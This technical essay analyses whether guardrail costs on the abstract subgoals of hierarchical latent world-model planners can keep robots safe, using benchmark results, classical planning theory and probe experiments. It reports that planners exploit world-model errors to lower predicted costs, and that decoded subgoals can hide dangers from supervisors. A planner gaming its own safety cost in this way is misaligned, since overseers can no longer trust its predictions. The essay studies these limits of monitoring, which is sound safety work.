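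DINO-WM adds a predictor with 25 million parameters to DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder that is kept frozen. Its best-known test is Push-T, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The model was trained on about 18,500 recorded trajectories. The planner succeeded in 84 percent of trials when the goal was 25 time steps away, 55 percent at 50 steps and 17 percent at 75. A larger version, with 98 million parameters in total instead of 44 million, did worse on the two longer tasks, succeeding in 35 and 15 percent of trials. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* does not give the number of Push-T trials behind these percentages.

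Push-T contains a disc, a block and a target. Nothing in it can break or get hurt, so even a perfect success rate would not show how the planner behaves around something it must not touch.

### A second level that chooses the subgoals

HWM keeps the two single-level models and adds a coarser predictor in the same latent space. To train it for the robot arm, the researchers cut segments of up to four seconds from the recordings and pick a random moment between the start and end of each. The coarse predictor learns to predict the intermediate moment from the first, and the last from the intermediate one. Random moments do not mark meaningful stages of a task, so any meaning the subgoals have comes from the search for a route to the goal.

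With this second level and a single goal picture, the arm moved the cup correctly in 35 of 50 attempts and the box in 30 of 50, and it solved 25 of 35 drawer attempts. HWM did about as well with the cup as π0.5-DROID, a model that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to arm movements (70 percent against 68), and much better with the box (60 percent against 36). However, π0.5-DROID received its goals in words, and its testers had to try several phrasings to get it to put the cup in the right place. On Push-T, the second level raised success from 17 to 61 percent at 75 steps, but only from 84 to 89 percent at 25 steps.

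The robot trials contain fewer independent tests than attempts, because in almost every arrangement the arm either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time. With the cup, it did well in seven arrangements and badly in three. The published 95 percent confidence interval for the cup, 55 to 82 percent, assumes that all 50 attempts were independent. Counting each arrangement as one trial, with seven successes in ten, would give an interval from about 35 to 93 percent. The advantage over the single-level planner is still clear, since that planner failed in all ten arrangements.

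When the researchers gave HWM their own photographs as subgoals, its success rate was 80 percent with both objects. Using its predicted subgoals instead lowered that rate by 10 percentage points with the cup and 20 with the box. The researchers attribute most failures to imprecise perception, such as misjudged depth, and to near misses. They suspect that coarse subgoals lose details the lower level needs. A guardrail at level 2 could lose the same details, because an error of a few centimetres that makes the gripper miss a cup could also hide a collision with a finger.

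The team trained a decoder that turns subgoals back into pictures, but only to illustrate the results. A supervisor could in principle inspect these pictures before the arm moves, but this would be slow because the planner replans after every step. The pictures also get blurrier as the macro-actions get smaller.

A trial counted as a success if the object ended up in the target position, so an arm that knocked over a glass on the way would still have succeeded. In the drawer tests of Octo, another model that maps images directly to movements, the robot destroyed the drawer. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* mentions this in an appendix to explain why two other models have no drawer results. Octo is a baseline without a world model, so the accident is not evidence against HWM, but it shows how a success rate can leave out physical damage.

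### A separate latent space for each level

Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA in four simulated environments, AntMaze, FourRoom, Cube and Push-T. AntMaze is the maze with the four-legged robot mentioned earlier. In FourRoom, a dot finds its way through doors between four rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube and places it. Each figure is an average over 150 runs, with three separately trained models each attempting 50 tasks. In AntMaze, the robot succeeds if it comes within a distance of 1.0 of the goal position in 350 simulator steps or fewer.

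In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained most of these models with the published settings and ran the original planner on them. The success rates they measured are in brackets.

| Environment | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0% | 39.3% (45.3%) | 73.3% (58.7%) | 63.3% (62.0%) |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 81.3% (83.3%) | 96.0% (92.0%) | 80.0% (91.3%) |
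| Cube | 32.0% | 47.3% (48.0%) | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 45.3% (40.8%) | 17.3% (15.2%) | 0.7% (0.1%) |

Most of the replicated results are close to the originals. The best-known one, the rise from 18 to 73 percent on AntMaze, is smaller in the replication but still large. Three levels no longer outperform four on that task.

On Push-T, a third level makes the planner much worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is too little training data. A training clip for three levels has to cover 61 simulator steps within one recording, and many Push-T recordings are short, so the three-level model trains on only 58 percent as many clips as the single-level model, and the four-level model on 14 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the four-level failure to the length of a level-4 step, which covers 40 simulator steps, during which the disc may touch and leave the block several times.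 The two explanations are compatible. Li and colleagues also tried three other ways of planning with the same models and never got above 18.3 percent with three levels or 1.2 percent with four. These methods did not compensate for the weak models, and a guardrail at those levels would have to rely on the same predictions.

H-JEPA's success depends heavily on its subgoals. Zhang and colleagues had the three-level AntMaze model plan only at level 1, while measuring the distance to the goal in the space of level 2 or level 3. The success rate was 20.7 percent with level 2 and 22.0 percent with level 3, compared with 73.3 percent for the full procedure, in which upper levels pass subgoals down.

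Recordings that produce good subgoals may be poor for learning about accidents. In another AntMaze experiment, the researchers trained the two levels on different data. The best combination used erratic exploration for level 1 and orderly, goal-directed walks for level 2, and succeeded in 67 percent of trials. The reverse combination succeeded in 2 percent. An upper level trained mostly on competent walking has little data from which to learn what follows a fall or a collision, but it must predict those outcomes for a guardrail on its predictions to work.

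H-JEPA has not controlled a real robot. To test it on real scenes, Zhang and colleagues used DROID recordings and compared each planned path with the human operator's. They selected 16 clips of about seven seconds, with good lighting and clearly visible objects. A plan scores 100 percent if the gripper follows the operator's path exactly and 0 percent if it does no better than staying still. For one trained two-level model, scores ranged from 0 to 75 percent across the clips. The score covers only the gripper's position, not its rotation or grip.

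To find out what the score means, the researchers calculated it for simulated cube tasks whose outcomes they could also see. Every attempt below a certain score failed, and so did most attempts above it. They therefore treat a higher score as evidence that a planner is better, but don't claim to know how much better. The score is even less useful for judging safety, because a planned path five centimetres away from the operator's gets much the same score whether the deviation takes it through empty air or into a monitor.

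### Proposing plans instead of searching for them

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) removes the search at the upper level. Instead, a network takes the present latent state and, in one version, the two previous subgoals, and predicts the latent state 25 simulator steps later. It uses this prediction as the subgoal. The network learned only from demonstrations in which the T-shaped block reached its target, so its subgoals reflect what successful demonstrators tended to do next, and it needs no goal image. Level 1, the small world model of Maes and colleagues, then searches for the actions as before.

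Over 256 Push-T episodes, the better of Masip and colleagues' two versions succeeded in 91.8 percent of trials that started 75 steps before the end of a demonstration. The same world model without subgoals succeeded in 3.5 percent. From random starting positions, the success rates were 82.4 percent with subgoals and 0 percent without. The 91.8 percent can't be fairly compared with HWM's 61 percent, because the block always had to reach the same final position in the 75-step trials, while HWM had to reproduce arbitrary moments from the recordings.

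In the failure that Masip and colleagues illustrate, the subgoal looks correct, but the disc drifts away from it, leaves the playing area and does not return. They counted this as a failure because the block did not arrive. By the same rule, a trial in which the disc left the area briefly but the block still arrived would count as a success.

WARP-JEPA keeps the trained models of H-JEPA and replaces most of the search with networks that propose plans. These networks propose 32 candidates at the top level and 16 at each lower level. The world model predicts the outcome of each candidate, and the planner picks the one with the lowest cost. In the simplest version, a network produces all candidates in one pass. In the default version, the top-level network builds each plan step by step, and the world model predicts the result of each step before the network generates the next. Planning was roughly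 10 to 19 times faster on the longer tasks. With two levels, success rose from 45 to 79 percent on AntMaze and from 41 to 65 percent on Push-T.

Li and colleagues also examined why less searching produced better results, and their answer matters for guardrails. They took 192 segments from Push-T recordings and used the world model to predict how close various plans would come to the goal. Each goal was a later frame of the same recording, so the demonstrated actions did reach it. Yet the model gave those actions a median cost of 215, while the best of 32 proposals had a cost of 74 and plans found by gradient descent had a cost of 17.

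In 150 trials, gradient descent reached a cost of 17 and succeeded 42 percent of the time, while the proposals had a cost of 74 and succeeded 48 percent of the time. The difference in success could be chance, but the lower cost clearly did not lead to better results. In a second test, a few steps of gradient descent on the chosen proposal lowered the cost from 74 to 23, and success over 350 trials stayed at about 51 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that the search was partly exploiting errors in the world model. Gradient descent would lower a guardrail cost in the same objective in the same way, so a low predicted value would be weak evidence that the plan is safe. The third premise therefore fails in an ordinary benchmark, without unusual inputs or attempts to fool the system.

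### Things that resemble a guardrail

HWM was also tested in simulated mazes, where it plans routes around the walls even though its objective doesn't include them. Its predictor learned from random movements in 25 mazes that an agent pushing against a wall stays where it is, so a route through the wall doesn't get any closer to the goal. In 20 mazes outside the training set, HWM reached the goal in 83 percent of the trials in which start and goal were farthest apart. But the predictor rules out only what is physically impossible. If the robot were forbidden to cross a line painted on the floor, the predictor would correctly predict that crossing is possible, and the planner would take the shortcut.

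FourRoom contains something closer to a bystander, a second dot that moves by itself. In the simulator, the two dots pass through each other without effect, so a planner is not penalized for driving through the second dot, and there are no collisions to count.

The limits that HWM and H-JEPA place on macro-actions during search could also be mistaken for guardrails. They keep the predictor close to its training data, which is useful for any guardrail, but they don't separate harmless actions from harmful ones. Each limit excludes 4 percent of the stored values of one of a macro-action's four numbers. If the four numbers vary independently, about 15 percent of the macro-actions in the training data fall outside the permitted range, most of them presumably harmless. A violent shove would be allowed if it was common in the training data.

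In the DROID experiments, H-JEPA also limits the arm movements at level 1 to within two standard deviations of the average. This can make the arm somewhat safer, because an arm that moves less in each step usually hits things less hard. However, the limit stays the same even when a person is in front of the arm.

WARP-JEPA is trained with a term that keeps proposals close to demonstrated actions. If the demonstrators were careful, the proposals will tend to be careful too. The term doesn't encode why the demonstrators avoided something, so its effect is uncertain in a scene where copying their movements would be dangerous.

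Even the task cost can incidentally penalize some harm, because it compares the whole predicted scene with the goal picture. If that picture shows an intact vase, a plan that ends with a broken one has a somewhat higher cost, provided the latent state represents the vase. The planner would still choose that plan if a closer match elsewhere in the scene outweighed the difference. The task cost also does not penalize harm that is no longer visible at the end, such as when the arm strikes a person who then steps out of view.

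*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) comes closer to an explicit constraint. The model, which is distinct from Meta's V-JEPA 2, predicts a probability distribution over future states instead of a single state. An extension multiplies this distribution by a second one that can express a goal, a physical law or another constraint, so that states violating the constraint become improbable. Huang's experiment tested whether the model ignores noise, so it does not show how the extension affects safety. Applying a constraint to predictions also carries a risk. If a planner treated the combined distribution as a forecast, it could predict an intact vase because the constraint requires one, even if its actions would break the vase.

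### Where a guardrail cost could act

In LeCun's diagrams, guardrail costs apply to every state along the predicted trajectory, whereas the upper levels of HWM and H-JEPA evaluate only the last state. This matters because the subgoal is the first predicted state. The HWM planner for the robot arm starts by looking two macro-steps ahead, scoring the second predicted state and sending the first to the lower level as the subgoal. The two-level AntMaze planner predicts nine states, scores the ninth and sends down the first. If an engineer simply added a guardrail cost alongside the task cost, the subgoal would go unchecked until the plan was only one step long.

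Suppose the upper level compares two plans of three macro-steps each, with a guardrail weight of 10. Plan A ends at a cost of 0.2, but its first state is unsafe and has a guardrail cost of 1. Plan B ends at a cost of 0.5, and all its states are safe. If the guardrail covers only the last state, the planner picks A because 0.2 is lower than 0.5, and A's unsafe first state becomes the subgoal. If the guardrail covers all three states, A's total cost is 10.2 and the planner picks B.

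Applying the guardrail to the whole trajectory requires no extra predictions, because the planner must already compute the intermediate states to reach the last one. But the guardrail would have to run on each of them, which means 98,000 evaluations per decision for the two-level robot arm. Zhang and colleagues already use a sum of this form in their DROID experiments, where level 1 has to match all twelve subgoals from the level above. Adding guardrail costs would be a modest change to the program, but somebody would still have to supply the function that recognises an unsafe state.

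That function could be a yes-or-no rule in V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and HWM, because they choose among random samples, but H-JEPA's gradient descent needs a cost that changes gradually. HWM could use one function at both levels because they share a latent space, but the function would have to remain accurate on level 2's coarse predictions as well as on encoded camera images.

FF-JEPA has no upper-level objective to which a guardrail term could be added. One of its two versions is deterministic, so a guardrail could reject its subgoal but could not replace it. The other version starts from random noise and can produce several subgoals for a guardrail to choose from. Developers could also remove unsafe demonstrations from the training data, though this would again make safety depend on imitation. Either version could include a guardrail cost in its level 1 search.

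In WARP-JEPA, the natural place for a guardrail is the choice among candidate plans. Here too, it could be a yes-or-no rule, added without retraining the world model. But the networks that propose the candidates have learned to reach goals and copy demonstrations, and if all 32 plans lead past the same vase, choosing among them does not help. The lower levels always include one candidate whose actions are all zero, which could serve as a fallback wherever standing still is safe. On the longer tasks, between 9 and 33 percent of lower-level decisions still use gradient descent and would need their own guardrail.

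The upper levels do not take part in every decision. In H-JEPA, the plan gets shorter as the episode goes on, and once an upper level has only one step left, the planner skips it and the levels below plan directly toward the goal. HWM does something similar in its mazes, where level 1 plans the last 15 steps alone. Only a guardrail at a lower level could act during these final approaches, which is often when a real robot would make contact. On the Cube task, the third level of the three-level model starts with a one-step plan, so the planner always skips it and a guardrail there would never run.

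## What it means for an abstract subgoal to pass a safety check

A guardrail at level 2 evaluates a vector, such as the grid robot's subgoal (1.1, 0.9). Any danger comes from the situations the vector represents and from what the robot does to reach them. One vector usually represents many situations, and the robot can usually reach each of them in several ways, so a verdict on a subgoal is a claim about a collection of cases.

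### The situations behind one vector

Classical planning, in which engineers describe the world in logical statements instead of learned vectors, has a precise definition of this collection. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2015), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, treat an abstraction as a function $f$ that assigns exactly one abstract state to every detailed state. An abstract state $s$ then stands for the set of detailed states that $f$ maps to it:

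$$\gamma(s) = \{\, x : f(x) = s \,\}$$

In a two-level JEPA, $f$ is the encoder $E^{(2)}$. The grid robot's encoder drops the heading, so the level-2 state (1, 1) represents two situations, the robot facing east and the robot facing north.

Learned models complicate this in two ways. First, a predicted subgoal rarely matches the code of any real situation exactly. The grid robot, for example, stops at (1, 1) when its subgoal is (1.1, 0.9). The set that matters therefore includes every situation whose code is close enough for the lower level to stop there. Second, some information never reaches level 2. A kitchen with a child hiding behind a cupboard produces the same camera image as an empty kitchen, and so the same vector at every level.

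### Three claims about a subgoal

Let $R(g)$ be the set of refinements of a subgoal $g$ that the lower-level planner may use, $r^\star$ the one it will use, and $S$ the set of safe refinements. Passing the safety check could mean any of three things. The last column shows the result of testing each on the subgoal (1.1, 0.9) with a vase on (1, 0).

| Claim | In symbols | With a vase on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
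| Every refinement is safe | $R(g) \subseteq S$ | False, because going east first breaks the vase |
| Some refinement is safe | $R(g) \cap S \neq \varnothing$ | True, because going north first avoids it |
| The chosen refinement is safe | $r^\star \in S$ | Depends on how the planner breaks the tie |

The appropriate claim depends on who makes the choices that the subgoal leaves open. Planning theorists call an open choice angelic if the agent can pick the outcome it wants, and demonic if the environment picks, in which case a plan has to work for every outcome. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, a model omits the side from which a gripper approaches a block. The robot still controls the side, so the choice is angelic.

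The robot also chooses between the two routes around the grid. But the routes tie on distance to the subgoal, so unless level 1 has its own guardrail, the upper level has to treat that choice as demonic. Other people's actions are demonic in any case.

LeCun claimed in slides from 2023 and 2024 that guardrails ensure safety at every level. For a guardrail at level 2 to do this, it must pass a subgoal only if every permitted refinement is safe, because level 2 sets the subgoal before level 1 chooses a route. A check with this property is sound. Level 1 can restrict which refinements are permitted. If a hard limit at level 1 keeps the robot off the vase's cell, only the route through (0, 1) remains, and the subgoal can soundly pass. The level 2 guardrail then needs to confirm only that some safe refinement exists, but the level 1 guardrail provides most of the protection.

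With vases on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same hard limit leaves no refinement. Every member of an empty set is safe, so the formula in the first row holds for a subgoal the robot cannot reach. But the robot would still execute the closest match, so a sound check must cover failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Checking only the refinement that the lower search chooses looks easier, but this is a level-1 guardrail, and it gives no result until that search has finished. The robot also executes only the first few actions before it plans again, so it may never complete the route that passed.

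### The smallest possible error

Suppose that a share $p$ of the situations behind one vector is unsafe. A yes-or-no check that receives only the vector must give the same answer for all of them. If it passes the vector, it is wrong about the unsafe share, and if it blocks the vector, it is wrong about the rest:

$$\text{error} \geq \min(p,\; 1-p)$$

If 100 arrivals at the airport share a vector and 8 of them are unsafe, $p$ is 8 percent. Passing the vector admits the 8 unsafe arrivals and blocking it rejects the 92 safe ones, so no check based only on the vector can average fewer than 8 errors. A check that blocked the vector at random one time in ten would make 16.4 errors on average, 7.2 by admitting unsafe arrivals and 9.2 by rejecting safe ones. More labelled examples or a larger network can't lower the minimum. Only an encoder that separates the two groups, or an additional input such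 as the car's speed, could lower it.

Counting errors this way treats an accident and a needless refusal as equally bad. With $p$ at 8 percent, blocking is better if an accident is more than 11.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, because 92 divided by 8 is 11.5. A sound check would block at any $p$ above zero, which can rule out almost every subgoal.

Srivastava and colleagues show how quickly this happens with a robot that has to empty a dishwasher. Their abstract model records the position of each dish but omits exact shapes and the arm's speed and path. One could make the model correct by listing every outcome that the omitted details allow. But the list for every arm movement would then have to include fragments of dishes scattered across the kitchen in all possible ways, so a sound check on these abstract states would never let the robot move its arm.

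The share $p$ also depends on which rides one counts. Suppose 10 of the 92 safe rides and 6 of the 8 unsafe ones reach the airport within half an hour, because the unsafe drivers speed. If the lower level has only half an hour to carry out the subgoal, 37.5 percent of the rides that succeed are unsafe. A guardrail fitted to all 100 rides would put the share at 8 percent, an almost fivefold underestimate, even if it reproduced its training data perfectly.

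A guardrail cost can be a graded score instead of a yes-or-no check. It could return 0.08 for this vector and 0.01 for another, and the planner could choose the second subgoal. This would reduce accidents even though the cost wouldn't distinguish safe ways of reaching a subgoal from unsafe ones. This is a reasonable use of an upper guardrail, but it only estimates risk, which is much weaker than what LeCun originally promised.

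### Rules about states, paths and how things were obtained

A check on an end state can achieve more for some rules than for others. A rule may concern the state itself, the path to it, or how the agent obtained something. Checking the subgoal "be at the airport" gives a different result for each kind of rule.

| What the rule depends on | Example | Can the end state settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A state | The traveller is not in a restricted area | Yes, if the vector separates restricted areas from public ones |
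| A path | The taxi struck nobody on the way | No, except through traces that remain at the end |
| How something was obtained | The traveller paid for the taxi | No, and a film of the whole ride may not settle it either |

For a state rule, the minimum error is zero if the situations that share a vector either all satisfy the rule or all break it. "The robot is not in the corridor" meets this condition if the vector retains the robot's position. "The robot never enters the corridor" sounds similar but is a path rule, because it covers every moment of the journey. A robot that cut through the corridor would break this rule even if it ended up outside.

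A check on the end state can detect some harm done along the path, such as a broken vase, but it may miss a person struck by the taxi, who could be a mile behind by the time the traveller reaches the terminal. Engineers could add a memory to the state, such as a number that switches from 0 to 1 at the first collision and stays there. This turns the path rule into a state rule, though something at level 1 would have to detect the collision.

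The formulas of Zhang and colleagues also allow one upper-level state to encode a window of several consecutive lower-level states. If the window were as long as the stride, the upper encoder would receive every state along the path, but training would still determine how much of the path the vector keeps. In all their experiments, however, the window is one state long, so each upper-level state describes a single moment.

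Rules about consent, permission or how something was obtained can depend on facts that no camera records. A traveller who pays with a stolen card makes the same movements as one who pays with his own. Even a guardrail on every level-1 state would miss the theft, so the designer would need another source of information, such as a payment record.

Details omitted from the end state can also affect what happens next. In another example by Srivastava and colleagues, a robot picks up a block and places it elsewhere, but the abstract state does not record whether the gripper is holding anything. The model therefore allows two outcomes for "place", one in which the block moves and one in which it stays behind, but only the first can happen after a successful pickup. Srivastava and colleagues call an abstraction Markovian if the result of the next action doesn't depend on how the agent reached the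 abstract state. For example, "at the airport" isn't Markovian if one traveller boards his flight while another is met by police at the gate because he ran off without paying.

### Guarantees from classical planning

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers in classical planning have studied when a plan that leaves out details can be trusted. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) examines hierarchies that simplify a problem by ignoring some of each action's preconditions. For example, a travel planner might at first ignore that boarding requires a ticket. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the lower levels can complete every abstract plan without changing it. The paper also gives conditions that guarantee the property, which a program can test quickly from the descriptions of the actions.

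A designer can extend the property to cover safety by accepting a detailed plan as a solution only if it breaks no rule. The property then requires every abstract plan to have at least one safe refinement whenever the problem has a safe solution. The grid with two vases lacks the property, because it has a safe route to (3, 3) but no safe refinement of the subgoal.

Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call this property a strong requirement "not often met in practice", and they model what happens without it. In their model, each abstract plan has $B$ possible refinements at the next level, and each refinement is independently workable with a fixed probability $q$. Branching-process theory, which is also used to calculate the chance that a family line dies out, gives the chance that at least one chain of workable refinements reaches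 the bottom level.

If each plan has four refinements and each refinement has an even chance of being workable, at least one workable chain extends two levels down in 92 percent of cases. A planner that picked one refinement at random per level and never backtracked would find a workable chain in only 25 percent. HWM and H-JEPA don't pick at random, so these figures don't estimate their success rates, but they do show the value of backtracking, which neither planner does before the robot moves. Bacchus and Yang were concerned with computing time, and in their setting a failed refinement only requires another search. A robot that executes the closest match to an unworkable subgoal may break a vase.

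The downward refinement property guarantees a safe refinement but doesn't prevent the lower level from using an unsafe one. For that, one needs a description of everything the lower level might do. The angelic semantics of Marthi, Russell and Wolfe comes close. It describes each high-level action by the set $R$ of states that the agent can reach with some refinement of it. Computing this set exactly is often too expensive, so they bracket it between two others:

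$$R^- \subseteq R \subseteq R^+$$

The pessimistic set $R^-$ contains only states the agent can definitely reach. The optimistic set $R^+$ contains all reachable states and possibly some unreachable ones. If $R^-$ includes a goal state, the planner can commit to the action before working out the details. If $R^+$ includes no goal state, the planner can discard the action.

For safety, the optimistic and pessimistic sets exchange roles. If the optimistic set contains no unsafe state, no refinement ends in one, so a check that passes subgoals on this condition is sound for state rules. If the pessimistic set contains a safe state that meets the subgoal, we know only that the agent has at least one way to finish safely. When the optimistic set contains an unsafe state and the pessimistic set contains a safe one, the planner must examine the refinements or reject the subgoal.

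For path rules, the sets have to include the states along the way. The grid robot can reach (1, 1) in two moves only through (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the set of cells it might enter is {(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)}. A vase on (2, 0) is outside this set, so the subgoal passes. A check that uses a larger set is still sound, but it can reject safe plans. For example, the set of all 13 cells within two moves of the start includes (2, 0), so a check using it would reject the subgoal even though no two-move route to (1, 1) touches the vase.

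*Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) extended angelic semantics to robots that move through continuous space. Each abstract action is the set of all paths that meet a stated constraint, such as staying inside region 2 and ending in region 3. If region 2 contains nothing breakable, every path in that set is safe for breakable objects. The method found near-optimal plans in problems with $10^{13}$ states, so guaranteed bounds can work on large problems when the geometry is known.

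Vega-Brown and Roy compute bounds on the length or cost of the best path in a set. If the cost measured harm, a low upper bound would show only that a nearly harmless path exists. A sound check would have to calculate an upper bound on the harm of the worst path. Their framework could represent that calculation, but angelic planning doesn't need it because the agent is supposed to choose the best path.

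### What a learned latent space does not supply

All these guarantees require someone to have written down what the abstract states and actions mean. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* makes this explicit.

This 2024 paper pairs every high-level action with a low-level program that carries it out, and every high-level fact with a low-level formula. The abstraction is sound if each step in one description has a counterpart in the other. A planner can then reason at the high level and rely on the result holding at the low level. The formula for "at the airport" might list the coordinates of the terminal, but a JEPA has no such formula for its vectors.

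It also lacks a full list of the situations that the encoder maps to each vector, and nothing in the planner computes one. Engineers could search the training recordings for situations with nearby vectors. If they found 300 independent examples and all were safe, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that $p$ was below about 1 percent among situations like those recorded. That would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't bound $p$ among the situations a planner might select.

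The predictors of HWM and H-JEPA return one future state for each macro-action, but a sound check needs a set of states guaranteed to contain the real outcome. Engineers could draw a margin around the predicted vector. To choose its width, they would need a guaranteed limit on the prediction error and a way to convert latent distance into physical distance, and average test errors provide neither.

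The upper level also places few limits on what the lower level may do. A planner following one of Vega-Brown and Roy's abstract actions has to stay inside the stated region, but H-JEPA's level 1 only has to end up near the subgoal. The set of possible refinements is therefore wide, and any sound bound on it would be wide too.

The logical tests have no direct equivalent for learned predictors either. Srivastava and colleagues prove that an abstraction is Markovian if it keeps every fact that appears in the conditions of an action. An engineer can verify this by reading the action descriptions, but a learned predictor has no list of conditions to read.

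Sound checks are still possible for some rules if the bounds come from outside the learned model. If a controller limits a gripper to 0.25 metres per second and one level-2 step lasts two seconds, the gripper can't move more than half a metre during the step, whatever level 1 plans. If sensors also show that nobody is within that distance or can enter it during the step, no refinement can bring the gripper into contact with a person. This check relies on measured positions and a speed limit and doesn't use the subgoal vector.

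### Looking at decoded subgoals

A person could inspect a subgoal if a decoder network turned its vector back into an image, as the decoders in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* and H-JEPA do for illustration. A decoder learns from pairs of vectors and images, and it has to produce a colour for every pixel, even where the vector contains no information about that pixel.

What appears in those places depends on how the decoder was trained. Suppose 92 of the training images behind one vector show an intact vase and 8 show fragments. A decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs the average, an intact vase surrounded by faint fragments that an attentive inspector might notice. A decoder trained to produce sharp, realistic images would usually show a clear picture of an intact vase, even though the vector contained no information about the vase's condition.

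The decoder can also draw details it learned in training, even if its input doesn't contain them. In AntMaze, the maze is the same in every episode, so a decoder that receives only the robot's position could draw the correct walls around it. Zhang and colleagues' decoded images, which they present as a sign that the higher levels retain the layout of the maze, are therefore weak evidence of that, though they are good evidence that those levels retain the robot's position.

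In FourRoom, the second dot fades from the decoded pictures at higher levels, while the controlled dot stays visible. A researcher can notice the loss by comparing the pictures with the original image, but a supervisor who sees only the decoded subgoal might think the room is otherwise empty, which is the wrong conclusion if the missing dot stands for a person.

One can test whether a vector contains a detail by encoding two scenes that differ only in that detail and decoding both. If the decoded images show the same difference as the scenes across many such pairs, the vector contains the detail, at least in scenes like those. If the images don't differ, the encoder may have dropped the detail or the decoder may be unable to reproduce it.

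A decoder that produced a different plausible image each time could show some of the different situations that a vector represents. With 8 percent of those situations unsafe, an inspector would need 36 independent images to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one unsafe situation. This assumes that the decoder draws unsafe situations as often as they occur, and the images would still reveal only dangers visible in the final scene.

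Zhang and colleagues suggest aligning upper-level vectors with language in future work, so that people can specify goals in words. This might also give each subgoal a caption, which a supervisor could read faster than a picture. But a caption such as "at the airport" describes what the situations represented by the vector have in common, and a safety check often depends on how they differ.

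## What learned abstract states keep and what they lose

LeCun's argument for guardrails depends on the states at each level containing the information needed to compute the safety costs. Decoded pictures are weak evidence for this, but Zhang and colleagues also tested H-JEPA more directly by measuring how accurately a small network could recover particular quantities, such as the position of a moving dot, from the vectors at each level.

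### How a probe works

The researchers first freeze the trained world model so that the measurement cannot change its vectors. They then encode recordings held back from training and, for each level and each quantity, train a separate small network to predict the quantity from a vector, using correct answers from the simulator. Researchers call such a readout a probe when they use it to find out what a vector contains. In FourRoom, the environment with four rooms and two dots, each probe was trained on 160,000 time steps and tested on another 40,000.

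The score is a normalised error. For a quantity with $D$ components, such as the two coordinates of a position, it is

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{\text{mean of } (\hat q_d - q_d)^2}{\text{variance of } q_d}$$

where $q_d$ is the true value and $\hat q_d$ the probe's output. A score of 0 means that the probe recovers the quantity exactly. A probe that ignored the vector and always answered with the average would score 1.

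Whether a score is good enough for a guardrail depends on the size of the space. If a person is equally likely to stand anywhere in a hall 10 metres wide, the standard deviation of their position across it is 2.9 metres. An error of 0.01 then corresponds to a typical miss of 29 centimetres, and an error of 0.25 to a miss of 1.4 metres. A guardrail that must keep a robot half a metre away from people could perhaps work with the first readout but not with the second.

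A low probe error shows that a small network can recover the information from the vector. A high error is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a larger network might recover it. The probes also received encoded camera frames, whereas a guardrail on a subgoal has to evaluate a predicted vector. Prediction can add errors, so the probe results are closer to a best case.

### What fades at higher levels

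In FourRoom, the position of the dot that the planner controls stayed easy to recover at all four levels, while the position of the independently moving dot became harder to recover at each higher level. Similarly, in AntMaze, the higher levels kept the robot's location in the maze but gradually lost its body state, which consists of 27 numbers for the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the eight leg joints and the speeds of all these parts. Level 1 receives these numbers directly from the robot's sensors, so the loss at higher levels is not caused by difficulty seeing the body.

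Zhang and colleagues did not find this selective abstraction everywhere. In Push-T, the probes recovered the positions of the disc and the block, the block's orientation and the disc's velocity about as well from level 2 as from level 1. The same was true of the cube and the arm in Cube, including the arm's joint velocities, and of the quantities they probed in DROID, the collection of real robot recordings.

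The researchers relate this difference to how quickly each quantity changes. They compute each quantity's average frequency, weighted by how strongly it fluctuates at each frequency, then divide the highest average in an environment by the lowest. This ratio, the frequency gap, was between 3.1 and 12.7 in FourRoom, AntMaze and Humanoid (which has a simulated human body), and the faster quantities faded in all three. In Push-T, Cube and DROID, the gap was between 1.2 and 1.6, and little faded. In one typical AntMaze episode, the robot's location had a characteristic period of about 35 level-1 steps, compared with about 4 for its body.

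Six environments are too few to establish a rule. Zhang and colleagues also point out that fast motion can be predictable if it is regular, so the frequency gap is only a rough proxy for predictability.

The results from the manipulation tasks show that an upper level can retain an arm's pose, but they don't show that it would retain a person who walks past the arm. Push-T and Cube contain no bystander, and the disc or the arm causes all the motion in them. The comparison across six environments also covers only the step from level 1 to level 2. For DROID, a small change between the levels doesn't mean that either level is accurate, because if level 1 has already lost most of the information about a quantity, level 2 can lose little more.

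### Why the second dot disappears

The independent dot moves smoothly most of the time, at the same speed as the controlled one, but occasionally it jumps to a random free place. The average time between jumps is 35 simulator steps. If a jump is equally likely at every moment, the chance of at least one jump within $k$ steps is

$$p = 1 - e^{-k/35}$$

One prediction covers 5 simulator steps at level 1, and the number doubles with each level.

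| Level | Simulator steps per prediction | Chance of at least one jump | Lowest possible normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 25% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 20 | 44% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 40 | 68% | 0.90 |

The last column gives the normalised error of an ideal forecaster that has the dot's exact current position and predicts its smooth motion perfectly, but cannot predict the jumps. It minimises squared error by predicting a weighted average of where the dot would be without a jump and the mean of all positions. Its error is $1 - (1-p)^2$, which is 0.90 at level 4, so even the exact current position helps very little in predicting a single position 40 steps later. A real predictor would do worse because the smooth motion is also partly random.

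These figures assume jumps are independent. Zhang and colleagues describe the intervals as "Poisson-distributed", which could also mean the waiting times cluster around 35 steps. The chances would then be about 14, 29, 57 and 98 percent, which is the same pattern but with an even worse result at the top level.

Training therefore favors dropping the dot. Leaving it out lowers the prediction error, and because SIGReg stops the encoder from keeping the freed coordinates constant, the encoder fills them with something more predictable. The dot's position is still fairly predictable at level 1, but at level 4 it is too unpredictable to be worth the coordinates it takes up.

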